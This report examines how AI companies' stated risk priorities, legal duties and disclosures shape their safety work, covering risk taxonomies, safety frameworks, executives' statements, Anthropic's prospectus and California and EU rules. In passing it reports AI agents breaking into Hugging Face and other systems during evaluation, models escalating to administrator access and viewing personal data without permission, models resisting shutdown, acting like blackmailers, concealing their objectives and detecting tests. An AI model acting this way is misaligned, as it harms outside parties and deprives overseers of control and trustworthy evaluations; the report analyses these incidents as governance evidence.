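# How AI companies' stated risk priorities shape which safety work they fund and disclose

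## Kinds of AI risk and kinds of safety work

Companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write text and code and carry out tasks on a computer, publish a lot about its risks. The best known include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the French company Mistral. The risks range from a chatbot that makes a distressed user feel worse to an AI system that nobody can switch off. No company can put equal effort into all of them, so its leaders have to choose which to prioritize.

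A stated priority is a risk that a company or its leaders publicly say deserves the most attention. It is unclear how much these statements affect what companies do. A company that says it worries most about biological weapons may spend more on preventing them, publish more research on them and tell the public more about them than a company with other priorities. Laws, lawsuits, customers and accidents may instead determine spending, research and disclosure, whatever leaders say.

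### Three kinds of risk

Everyday harm is damage to people from ordinary use of AI products, such as worsened mental distress, fraud, discrimination or false information. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies say about AI risk, gives the example of a hospital that uses an image model to diagnose skin cancer. If the model is less accurate on darker skin, some patients get worse care, though nobody at the hospital intended harm.

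Weapons misuse is the deliberate use of AI to make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon, but released them anyway with extra safeguards. The companies were worried about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, because criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations.

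Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues write that the system must have the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems were not capable enough to escape control.

Then, in July, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was evaluating them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) also got into other companies' systems and had improvised a message board to move through the network. This is the closest real example of loss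 of control, but it fits only half the definition, because the agents did things OpenAI did not intend but nothing in these accounts shows that people were unable to stop them.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large economic damage, and each law and company sets its own threshold. In the expert survey that Saeri and colleagues draw on, the examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Weapons misuse and loss of control can both reach that scale, though most individual cases of either would not.

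The three kinds overlap because everyday harm is defined by its setting, weapons risk by what somebody is trying to make, and loss of control by who is in charge. A scammer who uses a chatbot to impersonate somebody's bank, for example, is using an ordinary product in a fairly ordinary way and is also acting with malice. This report counts fraud as everyday harm, but a company could reasonably file it under misuse. Similarly, the hacking skill that would make a model useful to a criminal is the same skill that OpenAI's agents used with no criminal directing them, so one test of hacking ability is relevant to two kinds of risk.

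### The MIT list of 24 risks

Comparing the risks that AI companies list requires a list written independently of them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled one in *The AI Risk Repository* from existing classifications of AI risks, which they found by searching the literature and asking experts. For the March 2026 version, they extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents and used them to build and fill a scheme of 24 risks in seven domains.

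The table gives the short names that Saeri and colleagues use. The last column is a rough match to the three kinds above and is not part of MIT's scheme.

| Domain | Risks | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance | Everyday harm |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities | Mostly everyday harm |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality | Everyday harm |
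| Malicious actors | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams | Weapons misuse for weapons and cyberattacks; everyday harm for fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | Everyday harm |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human creativity; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | None of the three |
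| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; capability and robustness; transparency and interpretability; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | Loss of control for misalignment; mixed for the rest |

(Names are safer than numbers when using the list. The published paper and the project's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, number fraud and weapons the opposite way round.)

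Slattery and colleagues' second scheme helps with the overlaps by classifying each risk according to whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. Fraud has an intentional human cause and the skin-cancer model an unintentional AI one, though both risks arise after release. Risks in the same setting can therefore need quite different remedies.

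Company lists can cover very few of the 24 entries. OpenAI's three main test categories in 2025 (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) all fit inside two, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The 74 source documents were also narrow, covering only 8 of the 24 on average, and a short list doesn't necessarily mean a company ignores other risks. It can deal with discrimination or privacy under a policy separate from its list of severe risks.

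The MIT list is neutral only in a limited sense. It does not rank risks or record how likely or severe each one is, so counting entries gives a pandemic the same weight as toxic chatbot replies. It also reflects which risks its source documents happened to cover. AI welfare appears in 3% of them and multi-agent risks in 7%, which could mean that these risks matter little or that few people had studied them yet. The list can show that a company has left out a risk, but not whether the company should have included it.

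### What counts as safety work

Companies use the word "safety" for at least seven sorts of activity:

- Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. One common method is to train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Push it too far, and the model learns to flatter or mislead the raters.
- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, say, or break into a network.
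- Misuse safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, and checking who the users are.
- Monitoring means watching users for signs of abuse and watching models for signs of deception, partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
- Security keeps thieves away from a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and keeps models under test inside their test environment.
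- Content moderation blocks or removes prohibited material such as hate speech and sexual images of children.
- User protection looks after people who use the product more or less as intended, for instance teenagers, or users in a mental health crisis.

The amount of safety work a company does depends heavily on which of these one counts. A company might have 40 alignment researchers, 20 people testing for dangerous capabilities, 40 security engineers and 300 content moderators. Counting only the researchers and testers gives 60 safety staff, two-thirds of them working on alignment. Including the security engineers lowers alignment's share to 40%, and including the moderators as well lowers it to 10%. Critics could therefore use correct figures to argue either that the company neglects everyday harm or that it neglects loss of control.

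Much of the work also has more than one purpose. Training on human ratings makes a chatbot less harmful, but also more pleasant to use and so easier to sell. Security protects the public from stolen models and the company from losing trade secrets. A filter that catches questions about nerve agents may share most of its components with one that catches abusive images. There is no correct way to split such costs between "safety" and "product", or between one risk and another, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count more of the spending as safety.

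Independent bodies also change which risks they include. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those four subjects to others.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. Most rest on if-then commitments: if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will add certain protections or hold the model back. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework, not including Mistral. This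 report uses OpenAI's term "tracked category" for any risk that a company's framework obliges it to test for. The most common tracked categories were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Such comparisons date quickly. *Common Elements* used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

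A threshold is the level of ability in a tracked category at which a company requires stronger safeguards. In the framework that METR compared, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could for example enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, needs them during development. Microsoft grades the same danger partly by the education of the person the model helps, and xAI relies on benchmark scores. Two companies can therefore test equally capable models and truthfully report different results. Words like "meaningful" also leave a lot to judgement. Bengio and colleagues note that AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation or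 nuclear power.

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a new model. It usually also outlines how the company trained the model and where the model falls short. It is often the best place for outsiders to see a framework in use, because it tends to include the test results for each tracked category. But the company writes the card and decides what to include. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good score may be weaker evidence of behaviour in ordinary use than it once was.

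### The chain from statement to public debate

Stated priorities could shape what a company does through a series of steps. Suppose a chief executive says that biological weapons are the company's greatest worry. The company adds them to its framework as a tracked category, then hires biologists and sets aside computing power. The biologists run tests and publish research, and their results fill many pages of the next system card. Journalists and legislators then discuss biological weapons because that is what they have been given to read. Each connection between these steps could hold or fail separately.

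A rival explanation is that outside events drive what companies state, fund and disclose. On this view, a company lists a risk category because a law requires it, forms a team after a lawsuit over a user's death, and runs security tests because a large customer asks for them. Its chief executive then calls this work a priority, though the company had to do it anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, provides some support. Its reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Once such a law applies, a catastrophic category in a company's framework is very weak evidence of what its leaders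 care about.

The earliest frameworks, however, predate these requirements. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and before SB 53. Neither required Anthropic to act, though it may well have expected regulation.

A company's staffing could also shape its stated priorities. A company that happens to employ many alignment researchers will probably have leaders who talk about loss of control as a result.

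The most useful evidence comes from companies that face the same pressure but state different priorities. If they all respond to a new law in the same way, the law explains the response. If their spending and research still differ as their statements would predict, the statements, or the convictions behind them, probably explain part of the difference. Changes over time are also useful evidence, especially when a company changes its stated priority while little has changed outside it, but such clear cases are rare.

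All of this requires separating what a company says from what it does. Saeri and colleagues, who coded large companies' public statements against the 24 risks, warn that disclosure is an imperfect guide to conduct. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors, or it may mention a risk for form's sake and do nothing about it. Scoring the documents more carefully does not solve this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which is a good way to measure how much companies have promised. It does not show whether they keep those promises, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks and no standard audits.

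Even a plainly worded promise can be disputed. Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that when the newsletter asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. The higher score looks like a material increase in performance, although a gain on one benchmark does not make a model dangerous.

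The Hugging Face breach provides more detailed evidence of how OpenAI acted, some of it favorable and some not. On June 27, weeks before the company's announcement, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, so the monitoring it had paid for worked. But the on-call staff looked into the alert and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A statement of priorities would not have revealed either fact, and outsiders know about the alert from OpenAI's own account of the incident, which Axios reported.

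## What company leaders say they worry about, and to whom

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. That autumn, within about a month of each other, the heads of several AI companies said publicly what they feared from their own products. Most of these leaders accept that AI could do catastrophic damage, but they disagree about who should prevent it and how much everyday harm the public should accept in return for the technology.

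### The chief executives

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the plainest ranking of risks. On Politico's podcast *Decoded* at the start of October, he explained how his view of AI rules differed from that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, and that he would not restrict access to AI to rule out every scam, misuse and major hack. He said people should "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", and refuse the catastrophic ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*).

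Altman treats scams as a tolerable everyday harm, but *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he does not accept a serious loss of control. Weapons misuse is harder to place, because he included major hacks among the things he would not restrict AI to prevent, yet cyberattacks are one of the three main categories of danger that OpenAI tests its models for. Presumably he thinks a hack becomes unacceptable at some size, but neither account of the interview gives one. The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to classify. The limited damage suggests a bounded risk, but nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to do it, and a loss of control would begin that way.

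Altman also warned that if governments or companies restrict AI too tightly, most people will lose the power and benefits it could give them. He told Politico that some people want a single lab to hold the technology and share out the gains, and he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules Anthropic proposes would apply only to the most advanced models. If so, the two companies may be closer than Altman suggested, since he too wants protection from the catastrophic risks such models could bring.

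Amodei had published an essay three weeks earlier that asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to demand tests and audits and to block or reverse a model's release. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he nonetheless warns against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

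Altman backed Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown the same day. This support required nothing of OpenAI until its competitors also agreed to slow down. He also said that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its own staff. That is better evidence of a real priority, because the testers will know whether they got it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a position somewhere between the two at an AI summit in Dublin on October 14. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) takes its title from his description of the year's break-ins. He said current systems are too weak to do major damage, but worse incidents could come within a year or two if security does not catch up. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that follows Reuters, adds that he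 wants AI companies to copy the precautions that biology and nuclear power use for their most critical systems, and that he supports an international body to set common safety standards in proportion to the risk. He had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called 2026 "sobering" at the same summit. He asked for safety brakes on AI and new laws, and said that parts of the industry needed to get over their allergy to regulation. He talked more about remedies than about any one danger, so his speech is weaker evidence of which risk Microsoft puts first.

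*Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that Elon Musk of xAI had also called for "pacing" AI development in September. It also points out that Altman and Amodei were publicly worrying about runaway AI in the 2010s, before either had a chatbot to sell. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the worry to suit their present businesses. How forcefully they voice it now, and which remedies they propose, could still depend on what suits OpenAI and Anthropic.

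### Zuckerberg's case for leaving safety to the market

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, declined to join the call and opposed a coordinated slowdown. In September he said each company should make sure its own technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) places him closer to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has told AI companies to run as fast as they can.

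Zuckerberg argues that customers give companies a natural incentive to fix misalignment. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he said, as quoted in Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026). Legal liability would add to the pressure. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he accepts that a company could pause development over safety concerns. He rejects companies doing so together.

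The market gives AI companies a reason to prevent failures that hurt their own users. If an agent books the wrong flight or deletes a file, its user notices and switches to a competitor. This incentive is much weaker when the damage falls on somebody else. Hugging Face did not choose to have OpenAI's agents inside its network, and it could not protect itself by switching providers. Liability is supposed to cover such cases, but a company can only pay damages up to what it owns or has insured. Anthropic has told investors that one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The market incentive also depends on users seeing misalignment when it happens, and they would not know to complain about a model that hides its aims.

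Zuckerberg's second objection is to the goal itself. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reports that in July he said it was "literally impossible" to build one benevolent superintelligence that suits everyone at once. Like Altman, he distrusts the idea of a single system or lab acting for the whole world, and both men treat concentrated power as a reason to spread AI widely. Others who worry about concentrated power could instead conclude, for instance, that AI companies need more outside control.

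### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the same dangers to potential investors on October 26, when it published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. American securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong with their investment, even though the company wants them to buy the shares.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is very long. Nolan counts about 94 pages in a filing of roughly 300, and Ortutay counts 93 of 335. Ortutay compares this with the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI and used 38 pages out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

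Length is a poor measure of how much Anthropic worries about extinction, though, so readers have to look at the wording. The second-longest text in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology few people consider an extinction risk. Anthropic's pages also cover staff who might leave, computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, local opposition to data centres and a dispute with the Pentagon.

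In the sentence that made headlines, Anthropic warns that advanced AI built and run without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse or weaponize it or give it a lot of autonomy. It adds that this concern exists even "within our organization". Elsewhere it warns that misalignment or a drive for self-preservation could lead systems to "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also mentions malware, phishing and chemical weapons as examples of misuse, and says that misuse in biology could do more harm than the cyberattacks that have already happened.

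In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes commentaries on AI companies' documents, argues that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He writes that existential risk appears in the filing "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats misalignment mostly as a prosaic matter. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

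The complaint about grammar is half right. The main verb of the famous sentence, "pose", is active, with AI systems as its subject. The passive verbs are in the conditions, which don't name who misuses the systems or lets them run. Anthropic also presents the danger as a concern that people have, which is weaker than saying that Anthropic itself expects it, and doesn't mention that it is one of the companies building the systems. The complaint about brevity is harder to judge. Two headings in Mowshowitz's own commentary are about people who worry that AI will kill everyone, so the subject evidently comes up more than once.

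He is less convincing on whether the filing treats misalignment as prosaic. Many of the warnings do end with a dull phrase such as "could adversely affect our business", but this is what a risk factor is for. The warnings themselves are fairly specific:

- Anthropic says that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.
- Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
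- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to catch it.
- Four models gained access to other organisations' real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

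A company that only wanted to sound normal would be unlikely to have volunteered the second and third of these statements. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a similar one, that Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger on how likely the danger is. The passages that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote give no probability, while Amodei himself puts it at 10% to 25%. "Could" covers anything from one chance in a million to near certainty, and investors who read only the headline sentence would probably guess far too low. Mills, however, calls these the most extreme risk factors any company has filed. Both judgements can be correct because Mills compares the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic believe.

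The larger difference between audiences is over slowing down. In September Amodei asked the industry to slow its progress. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic will not do this alone, except for letting in embedded outside evaluators. On this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Mills also notes that Anthropic ties its success to having the best models and admits that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since Amodei asked for everybody to slow down together. But that makes the stated priority depend on what competitors do, which was easier to miss in September.

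Anthropic's structure gives its founders' views some protection from shareholders. The company explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. New investors therefore cannot easily vote for different priorities. Customers and the need for computing power can still put commercial pressure on the company, and the founders can change their minds.

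Investors did not seem to mind the warnings. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price rose 17% on November 19, the first day of trading. Ortutay suggests that the warnings may even help, because the company presents itself to business customers as the responsible choice. If so, talk of catastrophe hurts Anthropic less than one might expect, so it is weaker evidence that the company's leaders would give something up to prevent one.

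### Staff who go further than their employers

Some employees were blunter. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by rushing towards systems that might improve themselves. The warning spread unusually far, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had when many earlier ones had not. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded by putting the probability that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) also repeats this figure.

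The disagreement between Coxon and Anthropic, his former employer, seems to be about conduct. Anthropic's leaders think the danger is a reason to build AI carefully and to ask everyone to slow down, while Coxon thought the companies were moving too recklessly for him to stay. The risk estimates do not suggest that management is complacent. Hubinger's starts at the same figure as Amodei's range and is arguably gloomier, because it has a deadline of ten years and Amodei's, at least as Nolan reports it, has none. A columnist in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered the public great confidence and no "receipts". That is a fair criticism of his warning as evidence about AI, but the warning is still some evidence about Anthropic, because he gave up a job over it.

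The episode also came at a sensitive time for Anthropic's lawyers. On September 10, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how they would word such a risk in the prospectus. By the end of that month, The Straits Times was reporting a phrase about existential risks from the planned filing. It is unclear whether the lawyers had written the phrase before Coxon resigned, so it can't be attributed to his resignation.

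### What listed companies acknowledge in writing

The best systematic count of what AI companies say about risk gives almost the opposite impression from these interviews and warnings, which suggest that the companies talk mainly about catastrophe. *Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, sorts companies' risk acknowledgements into the 24 risks on the MIT list. A risk acknowledgement is a public statement in which a company recognises that a given AI risk exists or is relevant to it.

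The researchers took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025, and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched each company's website, added its latest annual report, and used AI agents to look for documents they had missed. They then emailed the 178 companies they had contact details for to ask for corrections, and 16 answered. The final collection had 539 documents. A language model labelled the 7,085 passages that contained relevant terms, and a human reviewer made the final decision on every company and every risk.

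The model agreed with human coders rather better than the coders agreed with each other about whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Identifying which risk a passage was about was harder for both the model and the coders. When two people labelled the same passage, their lists of risks overlapped by only about half to two-thirds. The exact labels are therefore a bit uncertain, particularly for similar risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

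To find out which risks companies ought to mention, Saeri and colleagues used a companion survey of 272 experts. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, in this case three. The experts rated how likely each risk was to cause harm between 2025 and 2030 and how severe that harm would be. The table compares some of their judgements with the companies' statements.

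| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | Among the experts' five most severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| Misalignment | 2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | Yes |
| Power centralization | 0% | Yes |

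Across the whole list, the experts' ranking had little relation to the companies' ranking. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28, but it excludes a close match. About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk.

Most of these companies only use AI or build narrow tools with it, so their silence about misalignment is not very surprising. The 13 of the 100 that develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Alibaba, are more informative. They acknowledged about eight risks each, compared with the average of three. Yet only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, while 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination. With so few companies, one more or one fewer would change either figure by nearly eight percentage points, but no plausible recount would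 close the gap.

These results differ so much from what the best-known leaders say mostly because the study did not cover those leaders. Saeri and colleagues sampled publicly listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophe the most, were not listed when they drew the sample.

The choice of documents also matters. Saeri and colleagues excluded system cards, and they excluded interviews and speeches unless a company had published them as its official position. A speech like the one Hassabis gave in Dublin would probably not have counted for Alphabet. Annual reports, which companies write for their shareholders, made up 41% of the documents. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public. Their own data are consistent with this. Companies were more likely to acknowledge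 a risk if the experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it, but no more likely if the experts thought their sector was responsible for addressing it.

The study also counts mentions, not emphasis, so a single sentence about biased hiring software counts as much as a chapter on it. Google could acknowledge discrimination once and still spend most of its safety budget on misalignment. The 85% and 15% figures therefore measure what companies are willing to acknowledge publicly, not how they rank their worries. Timing may explain a little more, since the researchers collected nearly all the documents by February 2026, before the summer's break-ins.

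These allowances do not fully explain why Anthropic wrote at length about misalignment in its prospectus while most of the listed developers did not mention it. The prospectus was also a document for shareholders, and the large American developers in the sample must describe risk factors in their annual reports under broadly similar rules. Some of the difference could come from Anthropic's business, which consists almost entirely of AI, whereas Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Some could also come from the convictions of Anthropic's founders.

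A repeat of the study could include Anthropic. Based on its prospectus, the company would count as acknowledging misalignment, weapons and fraud. It would also count as acknowledging power centralization, because it warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. None of the 100 largest companies had acknowledged that risk.

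## How laws, customers and accidents shape the choice of risks

AI companies may stress different risks partly because of their founders' convictions, but outside pressures also influence the choice, and not always in the same direction. Laws for the most advanced models mostly concern catastrophes, consumer protection law concerns harm to ordinary users, and a customer may want fewer restrictions.

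### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter 2024 bill. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

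The definition of catastrophic risk is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
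- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most everyday harm doesn't meet the single-incident condition. Suppose a chatbot contributed to the deaths of 60 users in 60 separate conversations. The total is above 50, but each incident involves only one death, and talking to a distressed person is also not on the list of three. An image model that worsens care for thousands of patients is excluded for the same reasons. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises a model while it breaks into a bank also seems to fall outside the definition, regardless of how much he steals, because the model has human oversight.

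A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the company sets its own thresholds, and stricter promises put it at greater risk of breaking the law, so it has a reason to keep its framework vague.

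The duty to report incidents is also narrow. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, although Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the law as covering any loss of control. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get round their monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. OpenAI may have had no duty to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under this law, because the accounts of it mention no injuries.

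### The EU's list

The European Union starts from a wider idea of risk. Developers sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. They commit to assessing "systemic risks", which are roughly risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. Four of these are compulsory:

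- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include discrimination, sexual images of children, the concentration of power, and harm to privacy and public mental health. Companies must therefore consider everyday harms, but they may be able to exclude some of them, because a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue, for example, that biased hiring software does just as much harm when it runs on a much weaker model.

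The table shows roughly where some common harms fall.

| Harm | SB 53's catastrophic risks | The EU Code's four compulsory risks |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens a user's distress | Outside | Outside |
| A model discriminates in hiring or medicine | Outside | Outside |
| Fraud | Inside only if a model acts without oversight and one incident costs over $1 billion | Mostly outside |
| False information | Outside | Inside only as strategic manipulation |
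| A criminal supervises a model's cyberattack | Outside | Inside if the attack is large and sophisticated |
| A model helps somebody make a biological weapon | Inside, if the harm could be large enough | Inside |
| A model evades its developer's control | Inside, if the harm could be large enough | Inside |

The Code's rules on reporting incidents cover much more than the risks on its list. A signatory has five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death that its model led to, directly or indirectly, and 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. In Europe, signatories must therefore report a chatbot's part in a user's death, even though neither list of risks includes it. To report such deaths, a company needs staff who look for them, which probably creates at least some pressure to prevent them.

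Everyday harms can also have their own laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some American states were considering separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A framework written to satisfy SB 53 will therefore be mostly about catastrophes, even if the company also works on other harms.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #83*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Mistral are not signatories. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, and expects the United States to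 stick to self-regulation.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with a government task force in early December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The arrangement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

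None of these deadlines concerns a particular risk. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor to check either its tests for biological weapons or its protections for teenagers. The accord gives companies a reason to have procedures but lets them choose which risks those procedures cover.

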